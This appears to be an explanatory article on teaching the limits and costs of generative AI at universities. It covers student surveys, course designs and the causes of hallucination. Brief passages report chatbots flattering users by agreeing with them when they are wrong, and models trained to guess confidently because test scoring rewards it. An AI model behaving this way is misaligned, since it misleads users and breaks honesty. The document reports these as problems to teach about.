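# Teaching the limits and costs of generative AI in higher education

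## What is AI literacy, and why do universities teach the limits and costs of AI?

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill that people who do not build artificial intelligence need to understand, judge and use it. Universities began to teach it widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that can answer questions and write essays, in November 2022. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, software that produces text, images, code or other content on request. Most students now use such software, and a growing number of universities buy it for them.

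Part of the teaching is practical and covers how to phrase a request and which tool suits which job. Many proposals also cover the software's limits, such as hallucinations, which are false statements and invented sources that it presents as fact. They also include costs that fall largely on people other than the user, including writers whose work was used to train the software, workers who labelled and rated text for it, and communities that supply its data centres with electricity and water.

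### How developers make a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers build the model in stages, and most of its limits and costs can be traced to a particular stage.

Developers begin by collecting text, mainly from the web. *Teaching Critical AI Literacies*, Goodlad and Stoerger's guide for instructors at Rutgers University in New Jersey, puts the amount at most of the internet that software can copy automatically. Gaps and prejudices in this text tend to reappear in the model, and the collection stops on a particular date. The guide gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 with original training text that ended in 2021. Developers took much of the material without asking the people who wrote it, and they rarely publish its data provenance, the record of where it came from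 and on what terms they obtained it.

In the next stage, pretraining, the model works through the text one fragment at a time. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", it assigns a probability to every fragment that could follow. The training software then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the fragment that did follow slightly more probable next time. After trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text and has learned a lot of facts and grammar. But pretraining favours whatever is likely to come next in that kind of writing, whether or not it is true. If enough people have written "Sydney", the model gives "Sydney" some of the probability. This is at least part of the reason models hallucinate. Pretraining also uses a lot of electricity, because it occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and cooling them can take water.

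After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, people write examples of good answers, people or other models rate the model's answers, and automatic checks score tasks with a definite result, such as sums or code. The developer then adjusts the model to give more answers like those that scored well. This stage relies on data work, the paid human labour of labelling, writing, rating and screening out harmful content. Goodlad and Stoerger describe a workforce of millions of low-paid people. The ratings affect how the model responds to users as well as how accurate it is. If raters like answers that agree with them, the model will tend to agree with users even when they are wrong.

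In the last stage, deployment, the company puts the model behind a website or an app, usually with a search engine and other tools attached. Sometimes it deploys the model as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps. Every request takes computing power, so energy use grows as people use the model more. Users receive fluent prose that gives little sign of which sentences are false.

The limits of AI also change over time. Goodlad and Stoerger, describing the models of 2023, told instructors that chatbots make mistakes in three-digit multiplication and do not search the web. Neither is true of the leading chatbots of late 2026. An explanation of how failures arise stays accurate longer than a list of them, which instructors have to keep rewriting.

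### From computer literacy to AI literacy

The word "literacy" has attached itself to one technology after another. Williams, in *Thoughts on Situating AI Literacy*, traces the line: "computer literacy" gave way to "digital literacy", a term that Paul Gilster introduced in 1997, and "data literacy" followed in the 2010s, when big data was the fashion. AI literacy is the newest member of the family. (Whether literacy is the right word for any of this is a dispute of its own.)

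The usual definition of AI literacy comes from *What is AI Literacy?* (2020) by Duri Long and Brian Magerko, both then at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Guidry, in a literature overview for California State University, calls it the first major recent paper to define the term. Long and Magerko described AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people "critically evaluate AI technologies", communicate and work with AI effectively, and use it as a tool on the internet, at home and in their jobs. They considered digital literacy a prerequisite because a person who cannot use a computer will make little sense of AI. They did not include programming as a prerequisite, arguing that most people who meet AI in daily life will never need to program it and that a coding requirement would keep many learners out. They considered scientific literacy helpful but not necessary, and saw data literacy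 as overlapping with AI literacy wherever a system learns from data.

To fill in the definition, Long and Magerko read 150 documents, including research papers, textbooks, university syllabi and opinion polls. They wanted to know what experts think non-technical people should know about AI, and what those people already believe about it, rightly or wrongly. They sorted the answers into seventeen competencies under five headings, which cover what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it. They called the review exploratory and expected others to revise the list. They based the competencies on recommendations in the literature and did not test whether people who have them judge AI better than people who don't, and that question remained unanswered for several years.

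AI literacy has included the limits of AI from the beginning. One of Long and Magerko's competencies is recognising which problems suit AI and deciding when to rely on human skill instead. Another is explaining how the examples in a dataset can affect the results of a system trained on it. Following the data scholar Catherine D'Ignazio, they also recommended that learners write "data biographies", short accounts of who made a dataset, how they made it, and what is missing from it.

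Long and Magerko gave costs less attention. Their competency on ethics covers nine issues: privacy, employment, misinformation, machines that surpass human intelligence, ethical decision-making by machines, diversity in the profession, bias, transparency and accountability. "Employment" refers to the jobs that automation might take, not the jobs involved in making AI. The competency on the "human role in AI" covers people who program, choose and fine-tune models, but not people paid by the hour to label images. The nine issues also leave out energy use, water use and authors' consent to the use of their work. Long and Magerko wrote more than two years before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had reason to ask what text a chatbot was trained on or how much power it used.

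### Critical AI literacy

Critical AI literacy is AI literacy that also examines who makes AI, what it is made from, who is harmed, and when not to use it. Goodlad and Stoerger's list of harms to teach retains bias and misinformation from the 2020 version and adds the copying of protected work without consent, the surveillance of users, the energy and water that generative AI uses, the exploitation of crowdworkers, and the concentration of money, data and computing power in a few companies.

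Goodlad and Stoerger think students should learn about these harms whether or not the instructor uses the tools. An environmental science class might study the resources chatbots consume without using one, while another class might question a chatbot systematically to expose its biases. Students who object to giving a company their data may ask for a different assignment, and Goodlad and Stoerger advise instructors to have one ready.

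LLRX's *Beyond the Tool*, an essay for educators, sharply distinguishes teaching students to use AI from teaching them to examine it critically. It argues that the first approach treats AI as a neutral instrument, aims at efficiency and readiness for work, and reduces ethics to responsible use and avoiding plagiarism. The critical approach draws on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who taught reading as a way to question power, and has students ask who built a system and who gains or loses by it. In this view, the highest form of AI literacy is a reasoned decision not to use the tool.

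The contrast between teaching critical evaluation and teaching practical use is useful but overdrawn. Long and Magerko's definition of AI literacy includes both, and many courses teach some of each, including some of the programmes that universities call "AI fluency", which centre on using AI well in one's own subject. It is more useful to distinguish the limits of AI from its costs. Students who only want good work from a chatbot still have a selfish reason to learn where it goes wrong. They have no such reason to learn what a data worker earns or how much water a data centre evaporates, since neither fact will improve their essays. There may well be a good case for teaching the costs, but it has to rest on students' choices as consumers, voters and future employers, or on the value of understanding something they use every day.

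### How many students use AI, and how many are taught about it

Nearly all undergraduates in the United Kingdom use AI. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, taken in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. It found that 95% had used AI in at least one way that academic year, up from 66% in the 2024 edition. That figure includes the use of grammar checkers, Google Translate and automatic video captions, but a narrower question about generative AI and assessed work still gave 94%. Students mostly used AI to explain concepts or summarise articles, and 12% had put AI-written text directly into work they submitted.

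Other surveys give lower numbers. The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), with answers from 27,284 students, puts the share who use AI in their learning at 88% worldwide and 65% in the United States and Canada. Jisc's *A decade of digital insights* reports on more than 13,000 British higher education students in 2025/26. Only 44% of them used AI tools in their learning activities, which was still double the share of two years earlier. (Jisc is the body that provides British universities with digital services.)

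Jisc asked about teaching most directly, and 34% of its students said they had received training in the appropriate and effective use of AI. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 48% of undergraduates thought their teaching staff were helping them develop AI skills for their careers. In the Digital Education Council's survey, 29% agreed that their instructors were well equipped to guide them, and in the United States and Canada 17% did. The questions differ too much for their answers to be averaged, and none of them separates teaching about limits or costs from teaching how to get results. In every survey, though, more students use AI than report help with it.

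Students have views on the limits and costs of AI whether or not universities teach them. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of British undergraduates polled who said that false results made them less likely to use AI fell from 51% to 35%. The share who said the same of its environmental impact rose from 15% to 23%. The fall in concern about false results could mean that the tools had improved or that students had stopped checking, but the poll does not show which.

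### Why universities took the matter up

San Diego State University surveyed its students in 2023 because they had complained that one instructor encouraged AI while another, teaching the same course, forbade it. According to *Cal State students widely embrace AI tools but mistrust results* (Local News Matters, 2026), the academic senate then issued guidelines, and in 2025 it required every syllabus to state a policy. The university now requires first-year students to earn a short credential in AI. Confusion about the rules persists elsewhere. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* surveyed about 3,800 American students from an opt-in panel in October 2025 and found that 57% used AI in their coursework at least weekly, while 53% said their school discouraged or prohibited it.

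Universities then began buying generative AI tools. In February 2025 California State University, which includes San Diego State, announced an agreement with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT across its campuses. The Los Angeles Times article *A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses* (2026) reports a price of $17 million over 18 months, for 460,000 students and 63,000 employees. The University of Southern California followed, paying $3.1 million a year. In Britain, the share of undergraduates who said their institution provides generative AI tools rose from 9% in 2024 to 38% in 2026, according to Stephenson and Armstrong.

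A university that provides a chatbot has some responsibility for addressing its faults. More than 3,300 people signed a petition against the California contract. One student, a political science senior, told the Los Angeles Times that he had used his university account only once, citing the environmental impact, the local effects of data centres, the way companies train the models, and the loss of his own skills. The university still renewed the contract on the unanimous recommendation of a committee of students, faculty and staff, Michigan Public reported in *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026).

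The job market was another source of pressure. In California State University's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026), a survey with 80,626 student respondents, 82% worried about AI's effect on job security and about half wanted formal training. Participation was voluntary, so the figures may not represent the whole student body. One computer science student, who feared being left behind, wrote, "Even though I don't want to use it, I HAVE TO!" Quinnipiac University's *Americans Want College Students Taught AI but Wary of AI Use* (2026) found that the public also had mixed views, wanting students to learn to use AI but sceptical about its effect on their ability to learn.

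Many instructors are uneasy about generative AI too. In a survey of 1,057 US faculty members by the American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) and Elon University (2026), 95% expected it to make students too dependent on it. Higher Ed Dive reported that 41% of instructors in a July 2026 survey by Instructure, an education technology company, had received no formal training on AI.

The most recent argument is about fairness. In *Every student needs a minimum AI requirement*, Lima do Nascimento (2026) argues that now that nearly all students use AI, the digital divide is between those who can spot a false citation, or notice that a model is merely agreeing with them, and those who cannot. He adds that optional workshops attract the students who need them least, so every student should learn the limits of the systems in their own field during their first term. The California figures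 are consistent with part of his view. Students who are the first in their family to attend university use AI at nearly the same rate as their classmates, but more of them want formal training (53% against 45%). The survey did not measure whether they are worse at judging a chatbot's answers.

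## What do existing proposals and courses ask students to learn?

Ohio State University has gone further than most in making AI part of the degree. Starting with the class of 2029, it expects every undergraduate to graduate fluent in both their field and the application of AI to it. Axios' *How Ohio State is making AI part of every major* (2025) reports that the university has more than 45,000 undergraduates. According to Ohio State's *AI Fluency* pages, these students should be able to explain basic concepts such as machine learning and large language models, explore what common AI applications can and cannot do in their field, and explain how the quality of a system's input affects its output. They should also be able to use AI for a specific purpose and check the result, design a new application of AI for their discipline, and recommend how others in the discipline can use it responsibly.

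Only the last of these outcomes touches on costs. Students are expected to consider the "ethical, societal, environmental, legal, practical" implications of using AI, but the outcome doesn't mention the people who wrote or labelled the training data. Most of the outcomes are about getting good work out of AI, as the word "fluency" in the programme's name suggests. (Whether such programmes also advertise the product is a separate dispute.) The university does want students to recognise when AI is the wrong tool, and it lets instructors keep AI out of their courses altogether.

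### Effective, responsible and ethical use

MIT (2026) divides the subject more carefully, into three kinds of competence. In August a committee of professors, students and staff recommended that the university teach all three, starting at orientation and continuing throughout the curriculum. The recommendation had some urgency because, in a survey the previous autumn, more than two thirds of responding students expected AI to be important in their careers, but only 25% thought MIT was preparing them adequately to use it.

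The committee defines effective use as knowing how to specify a problem and verify an answer, when a model is likely to hallucinate, and when not to use AI at all. Responsible use starts with distinguishing AI that helps a person do better work from AI that does the work for them, which teaches them nothing. It also includes honestly disclosing AI's contribution to coursework, theses and published research. Ethical use covers the provenance of training data, bias, AI's tendency to make everyone's writing and ideas more alike, environmental impact, intellectual property, and when assistance becomes a false claim of authorship.

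A student can do well on one of these and badly on another. A student who has a chatbot write an essay, checks every citation and hands the essay in as their own work has used AI effectively but irresponsibly. Another may disclose every prompt without ever having asked how the developer obtained its training text. A course that teaches only verification and disclosure, as many do, therefore omits the ethical part.

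The committee says MIT has "not yet worked through" the ethical questions, and it wants students and staff to explore them together, without a set of approved answers. Many people on campus told the committee that they objected to companies training models on authors' work without explicit consent, and some refuse to use AI for that reason. Many were also worried about the energy and water that data centres use. The committee asks instructors to take students' reluctance seriously and, where the subject allows, to offer them an option that keeps AI use to a minimum. It also suggests that MIT use Parley, the platform through which students and staff use AI models, to publish estimates of each model's environmental impact, so that people see them when choosing a model.

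Data work is missing from the list. The report's introduction mentions the "overall human impact of the technology and the industry", but its recommendations on teaching never refer to the people who label data or rate answers.

### Proposals from writing teachers and critics

Teachers of writing had to respond to chatbots early. Two American professional bodies, the Modern Language Association (MLA) and the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), ran the MLA-CCCC Joint Task Force on Writing and AI from 2023 to early 2025. Its third working paper, *Building a Culture for Generative AI Literacy* (Adisa, Byrd and colleagues, 2024), was written with members of other teachers' and librarians' organisations. It sets out twelve outcomes, mainly for students early in their degrees.

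Three of the twelve items concern evaluating AI output for accuracy, relevance and bias. Several others ask students to notice when relying on AI keeps them from learning or from developing as writers, and to be able to explain why they used it for a particular task or chose not to. The list also includes prompting, as an extension of what writers already learn about audience, tone and genre, with a warning that the techniques will change as the models do. Adisa and colleagues define accuracy in practical terms, asking students to look up each reference in a library database, a search engine or print.

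The twelve outcomes barely cover the costs of generative AI. The privacy outcome has students ask what data a company collects from them and who profits from it, but it doesn't cover the text used to train the model. The paper's introduction mentions that people give feedback and moderate content behind the scenes, but none of the outcomes covers this work, and none mentions energy or water. Some teachers noticed the gap. *Actionable AI in the Humanities Classroom* (2025), the MLA-CCCC Joint Task Force on Writing and AI's account of a session with other teachers, reports that participants were interested in a statement on environmental impact and in more guidance on refusing to use AI.

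The Rutgers guide has the fullest treatment of costs. The university's Critical AI initiative now maintains Goodlad and Stoerger's text as a living document with many contributors, and the autumn 2025 version names five literacies. Students should be able to tell the AI of science fiction from the technology that exists. They should understand what generative AI is, including how developers collect the training data, what human work the models need, and how the models harm people and the environment. They should be able to tell hype from information, and chatbots from search engines (a line that has blurred now that chatbots search the web). They should also understand the dangers of the ELIZA effect (named after a simple 1960s chatbot), which is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because it converses like a person.

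In one of the guide's exercises, students describe an AI from a film or game, work out what technology it would need, and compare that with a current chatbot. In another, the class splits into groups that each read about one kind of harm, and then the class drafts its own recommendations for an ethical approach to the technology. Instructors can also ask students to help write the class's AI policy.

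Goodlad and Stoerger leave prompting out of the five literacies, partly because tips on it are already all over the internet. They also argue that writing a really good prompt may demand the same knowledge of the subject and control of the writing process as writing well. If so, students who don't learn to write well won't be good at prompting either. Goodlad and Stoerger prefer to have students probe a model for bias and error, which teaches students how it behaves without making them habitual users.

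They also doubt that a user can make AI ethical by using it well. Citing a chatbot properly does nothing for the writers whose work was used to train it, and careful prompting cannot undo the industry's harms. MIT's committee writes of "ethical use", which assumes that AI can be used ethically. A course based on that assumption will train students to make good decisions when they use AI, while one based on the Rutgers view will spend more time on companies, laws and working conditions, which students can do very little to change through their own use of AI.

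Olivia Guest, Iris van Rooij and other researchers set a much higher bar than Long and Magerko, who wanted a literacy for people with no technical background. In *AI Ain't Neutral*, Burns (2026) summarises their work as an effort to resist hype about generative AI and to reclaim universities from the technology companies. They define critical AI literacy as all the knowledge a person needs for "an expert-level critical perspective", including the ability to tell hype from sound claims in theoretical computer science. This standard suits academics who have to judge a vendor's promises or a colleague's paper. A first-year student is unlikely to reach it in a term, and the definition gives instructors little help in deciding what to teach in a particular class. It has influenced the attitude of courses more than their content. The Rutgers guide, for instance, repeats van Rooij's contentious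 description of the use of language models as a form of "automated plagiarism".

### Two courses, week by week

Burns, a librarian, taught a first-year course on AI and research to 18 honours students at Texas Tech University in autumn 2025. The class met twice a week for 80 minutes. It began with research ethics, definitions of AI, library searching and the history of computing. A session on anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a chatbot as a person, followed. Burns deliberately held it before the students started experimenting with the models. In the fourth and fifth weeks they compared chatbots and practised prompting. The sixth and seventh weeks had one session each on privacy, the environment, labour and copyright. The rest of the term covered misinformation and fake images, the handling of social data, and AI tools for research. It also included guest speakers, one of whom spoke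 about AI in comics.

For the first AI assignment, groups of students evaluated a chatbot with a worksheet. Each student then asked a chatbot about their own research topic, using at least five versions of a prompt, and judged the accuracy of the answers. Later the class compared the chatbots that publishers have built into library databases with commercial research tools such as Elicit and Scite. The students collected their work in a portfolio and finished with a short presentation, which they voted to turn into a video. Those who objected to chatbots could take part through the group work and discussions. There were no tests, and Burns offers only anecdotes about what the students learned. In one that is awkward for the critical approach, a few students liked the search chatbot Perplexity so much that they gave up Google for it, even after a discussion of the copyright lawsuits against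 its maker.

The three sessions on the environment, labour and copyright took up four of roughly 37 hours. In the environment session, students watched a video about people living near data centres in Virginia and discussed what residents can do when a company builds one in their neighbourhood. The copyright session covered American guidance on whether an AI can be an author. The labour lecture was about the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machinery in the early nineteenth century, and what they were fighting for.

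Burns's description of the lecture does not mention the people who label, rate and filter data for AI companies. This omission is odd because Burns built the course on data feminism, an approach to data science developed by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, and one of its principles is to make labour visible. The Luddites are a good way to introduce the question of whose jobs a machine takes, and the class also discussed training on authors' work as stolen labour. "AI and labour" on a syllabus could therefore refer to job losses, the use of authors' work or data work.

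The second course has a narrower aim, which is to teach students to write a literature review with the help of AI. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes this 13-week elective at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, which has no prerequisites and is open to graduate students and older undergraduates from any field. The class meets once a week for two hours and 40 minutes because practical work with AI does not fit into 50 minutes. Each meeting has about 45 minutes of instruction and 75 minutes of practice, followed by a discussion.

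The course has four modules, and students need the product of each for the next.

1. They learn to read a single paper with AI. They read the abstract, figures, introduction and conclusion alone, ask the AI to explain unfamiliar methods and terms, read the methods and results, and write down their own conclusions before looking at any AI summary. The assignment is a log of three papers.
2. They sort a collection of papers into categories. AI may draft the scheme, but students have to test it.
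3. They look for gaps in the research and report on the five that matter most.
4. They write the review, which runs to 3,000 to 4,000 words for undergraduates and 4,000 to 6,000 for graduates.

In the second module, students test the categories that the AI proposed. Raters independently sort a quarter of the papers into these categories, and the students calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. If p is the share of papers on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). Two raters who agree on 80% of papers, when they would agree on 50% by chance, score 0.6. A low score means that the categories are too vague to use, even if they looked convincing at first.

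Students submit a record with every assignment, showing the exact prompts, the answers, how they checked them and what errors they found. These weekly assignments count for 60% of the grade, and the final review for 25%. The course also teaches students to check some tools' output more thoroughly than others'. They must look up every reference that a general chatbot produces from its training data, but may check a sample of a quarter when a tool has extracted the information from papers it can access.

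Gogovi leaves the systematic lesson on hallucinations until the end of the third module. By then the students have met invented citations and statistics in their own topics, so learning the five types of hallucination helps explain errors that have already puzzled them. Other instructors could easily copy this order, but the evidence for it is Gogovi's observation of one class, not a comparison with a class that had the lesson first.

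The course treats ethics as a subject to study and not just a set of rules, but the ethics it covers is that of authorship: transparency, verification, attribution and responsibility for the argument. Its four modules take about 35 hours of class time and do not cover the sources of training data, data work or energy. That is reasonable for a course on literature reviews, but it shows that a serious, well-designed course can teach almost nothing about the costs of generative AI.

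### What they share and what they leave out

Four proposals and two courses are specific enough to compare topic by topic.

| Topic | Ohio State | MIT | Adisa and colleagues | Goodlad and Stoerger | Burns | Gogovi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How models work | Yes | Not listed | Background only | Yes | Yes | Briefly |
| Limits and checking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the main subject |
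| Sources of training data | No, only the quality of inputs | Yes | No, only users' own data | Yes | Yes, through copyright | No |
| Data work | No | No | No | Yes | No, other kinds of labour | No |
| Environment | Named once | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, one session | No |
| Bias | Not named | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in research results |
| Prompting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Option not to use AI | Instructors decide | Yes, where the subject allows | Yes | Yes | Yes | For some tasks |

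All six teach students that AI makes mistakes and that they have to check its output. All but the Rutgers guide teach prompting. They agree less on the other topics than the table suggests, because they use the same word for different lessons. For example, Goodlad and Stoerger use "bias" to mean racist and sexist stereotypes that models absorb from the web, while Gogovi uses it to mean that AI tools favour papers that are recent, in English, free to read or often cited.

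Students may also choose not to use AI for two different reasons. They may judge that a tool does not suit a task, which nearly everyone wants them to learn to do. Or they may think the tool would suit the task but refuse on principle because they object to how a company made it. Adisa and colleagues call for universities to recognise resistance and refusal as legitimate, and the Rutgers guide allows for both reasons. At Ohio State, the instructor may decline to use AI in a course, but the published outcomes include every student using it by graduation and do not mention students who would rather not.

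Environmental cost is the cost covered most often. Four of the six proposals and courses include it, although a one-word mention in a list of learning outcomes does not guarantee that the topic is taught. Training data comes next, usually as a copyright issue. Data work is covered least, and only the Rutgers guide treats it as something every student should know about.

Goodlad and Stoerger already included crowdworkers in their list of harms in 2023, so a lack of information does not explain why labour is left out. A more likely explanation is that the other two costs, copyright and energy, have advocates on campus. Academics are authors, and some have found that companies trained models on their books. Librarians deal with copyright every day, and climate researchers and student environmental groups can speak up about energy. At MIT, the community concerns that the committee reports are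 about authors' consent and data centres. Universities rarely hear from people who screen violent text for a living when they consult their members. This is an inference, but it fits the pattern. If it is right, labour will stay out of most courses until somebody deliberately adds it.

### A module, a course, or every subject

Universities also disagree about where in the degree this teaching should go. They can add a compulsory module to something all students already take, offer a separate course, or have every department teach AI within its own subject.

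Ohio State starts with a module in its Launch Seminar, which all first-year students take. The module has three units: what generative AI is and how it works, how to use it effectively and ethically, and how to use it thoughtfully through the rest of a degree. Ohio State (2025) reports that the seminar was due for revision anyway, and that more than 60 faculty and staff from more than ten parts of the university worked on the new units over the summer. After that first effort, the module takes little extra work to run because the seminar already has a place in the timetable and people to teach it, but the AI units displace other material.

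The main advantage of a common module is that it reaches all students, including those who, as Lima do Nascimento complained, skip optional workshops. San Diego State's compulsory credential has the same advantage. A common module also lets later instructors assume that students have at least heard of hallucinations.

The usual objection to short modules is that they can do little more than make students aware of AI's limits and costs. Gogovi argues that attending a workshop on the risks of AI does not teach a student to check its output, just as tutorials on a particular chatbot do not teach people to judge its answers. Nicole Brownlie of the University of Southern Queensland makes a similar case in Times Higher Education's *AI literacy cannot be bolted on to first-year courses* (2026). She argues that future nurses, lawyers and engineers need to practise judgement alongside the foundations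 of their field, and that rules about when to use AI are not enough.

A separate course gives students time to practise. The Lehigh elective has about 35 hours of class and the Texas Tech course slightly more, enough for students to make mistakes with AI, find them and try again. Gogovi also points to a course at George Mason University in Virginia, where students with no technical preparation spend a semester building simple classifiers, probing language models and designing projects in teams. Such courses are hard to offer to everyone. If a quarter of Ohio State's undergraduates are in their first year, teaching all of them, some 11,000 people, in classes the size of Burns's would take more than 600 sections. Larger classes would lose much of the discussion and individual checking that justified a separate course. An elective is affordable but reaches mostly students who are already interested.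 Ohio State also has an elective, "Unlocking Generative AI", open to students of every major.

Others want the teaching inside each subject. *Beyond technical skills* (2025), by geographers at the University of British Columbia, argues against both one-off lessons and treating AI literacy as a generic skill. In their seminars, the instructor explains why AI is relevant to a particular geographical task, the students try the task with selected tools, and the class then meets to examine the results for errors, bias and wider effects. The cycle then repeats with a new task. Adisa and colleagues likewise want the teaching planned across whole programmes, so that students do not learn it piecemeal. Patrice Seuwou of the University of Northampton makes the same case in Times Higher Education's *A programme-wide approach to AI literacy* (2026).

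The best argument for this arrangement comes from Gogovi, whose own course is for all disciplines. Gogovi writes that hallucinations in research tend to be plausible for the field and consistent with one another, which makes them hard to spot without deep knowledge of the subject. If so, a historian and a chemist need different practice, and a general course can give them a habit of checking but not the knowledge to recognize what looks wrong. Gogovi addresses this by having each student work on a topic from their own field all term. This helps, but an instructor in biostatistics would struggle to judge a student's work on medieval history.

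Teaching about AI within existing subjects adds no course to the timetable, but it takes time from those subjects. If each of thirty courses in a degree gave up one hour to AI, students would get nearly as much AI instruction as the Lehigh elective provides, but lose thirty hours of history or chemistry. Unless somebody coordinates those hours, the courses might also repeat the same material, such as the warning about invented citations. Instructors also have to be able to teach the material. The British Columbia geographers acknowledge that they probably know much more about AI than most of their colleagues, and that universities would have to pay for training. MIT's committee reached the same conclusion. It wants a person in each school to lead the work, a team of specialists to help instructors redesign their courses, and a fund for experiments, since the existing support staff have no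 time to spare.

The largest plans combine these arrangements. Ohio State follows its module with AI teaching in every major, and gave its colleges the 2025–26 academic year to decide which courses would cover which outcomes. MIT's committee proposes orientation sessions, AI components in final-year projects, instruction in the writing-intensive subjects, and "AI-intensive" courses within the major for departments that want them. MIT's proposals are only recommendations so far. Even a clear AI policy for every class, a more modest proposal, was not compulsory when term began, according to MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026).

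Most of the evidence for each arrangement comes from instructors describing their own classes, so it doesn't show which one works best. But the choice affects which topics get taught. A chemistry lecturer has good reason to show students how a chatbot gets a reaction wrong, and much less reason to spend the hour on what data workers earn. Departments that teach AI only through their own subjects will tend to cover its limits well but its costs only incidentally, except in fields such as law or environmental science where a cost is part of the subject. Costs that fall outside a department's subject fit more naturally in a common module or a separate course, provided its designers include them.

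## What should students learn about what AI can and cannot do?

All six proposals and courses compared above teach that AI makes mistakes. Instructors who teach this with a list of failures have to keep rewriting it, and in 2026 it could go out of date within a single term. Most of the reasons for these failures are simple enough to teach in a first-year class.

### Why a list of failures goes out of date

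In a lesson that compares a chatbot to a parrot, Peter Mawhorter of Wellesley College warns readers not to ask it how many r's are in "strawberry". Models did fail at this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 every time, when the correct answer is 1. Part of the cause is that a language model receives text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as single letters. But DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A student who tries the strawberry question on a leading chatbot today will probably conclude that the lesson is wrong.

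Evidence of what AI cannot do can go out of date during a single course. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether people and models can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test launched in March, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. An instructor planning an autumn course could reasonably have used that result to show that AI cannot cope with anything new. By November, before the course ended, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

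MIT's committee found in August 2026 that AI can already produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs, science problems and code. Credible answers are not necessarily correct, and the committee gives no marks or error rates. Still, instructors can no longer tell students that AI can't do the work in their degree, because students can easily test the claim.

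An outdated warning may do more harm than a missing one. Students who find that a chatbot can now count letters may wrongly assume that it has also stopped inventing citations. Instructors who use a list of failures could note the model and date beside each one and have every new class test them again. Students would then have to explain why some failures have disappeared and others have not, which requires knowing what causes them.

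### Why models hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, trace hallucination to one cause in pretraining and another in how developers score their models.

Pretraining teaches a model patterns, but some facts don't follow any. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. A person's birthday can't be inferred from other facts about them, so a model can get it right only if the date appeared in its training text, preferably often. Einstein's birthday appears on many web pages, but most people's birthdays do not. A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday can still produce a plausible date, because pretraining has taught it what birthdays look like. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

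They also estimate how often this will happen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more she hasn't seen. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in a text, it has probably left out many facts of the same kind.

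The proof compares writing a true statement with recognising one. A model that can write can also be used to recognise, by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that

share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged − two correction terms

where the statements to be judged are an even mixture of true and false. The corrections are small when there are many wrong answers for each right one (364 wrong dates for every birthday) and when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, as they tend to after pretraining. A model with no information about somebody's birthday can only judge such statements by chance, so it misjudges about half of them. Twice a half is one, and nearly every date it gives for that person will be wrong.

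Even so, not every system has to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database and a calculator would never hallucinate if it output "I don't know" to every question they couldn't answer. Their bound applies to models that have only been pretrained, and post-training could in principle remove most of the problem. The title of a related theoretical paper states its result: *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

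Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training has not removed the problem because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. A developer who wants a high score will therefore end up with a model that guesses. Students should find this easy to understand, since many of them have guessed on multiple-choice exams for the same reason.

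Their proposed remedy also comes from exams. The instructions would state a confidence level t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so an answer with probability p of being right earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than 0.9. A class could take a short quiz under both rules and count how many more questions students leave blank under the second.

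The clearest improvements have come where a model can check its answer against something. Reasoning models can check a letter count by spelling out the word. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) gave three commercial models a small program that tests whether a web link works. Confirmed broken links fell from 5–16% of cited links to under 1%, although the program could not classify another 10–20%. Even without such help, newer models invent less than older ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study by Walters and Wilder, who had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%.

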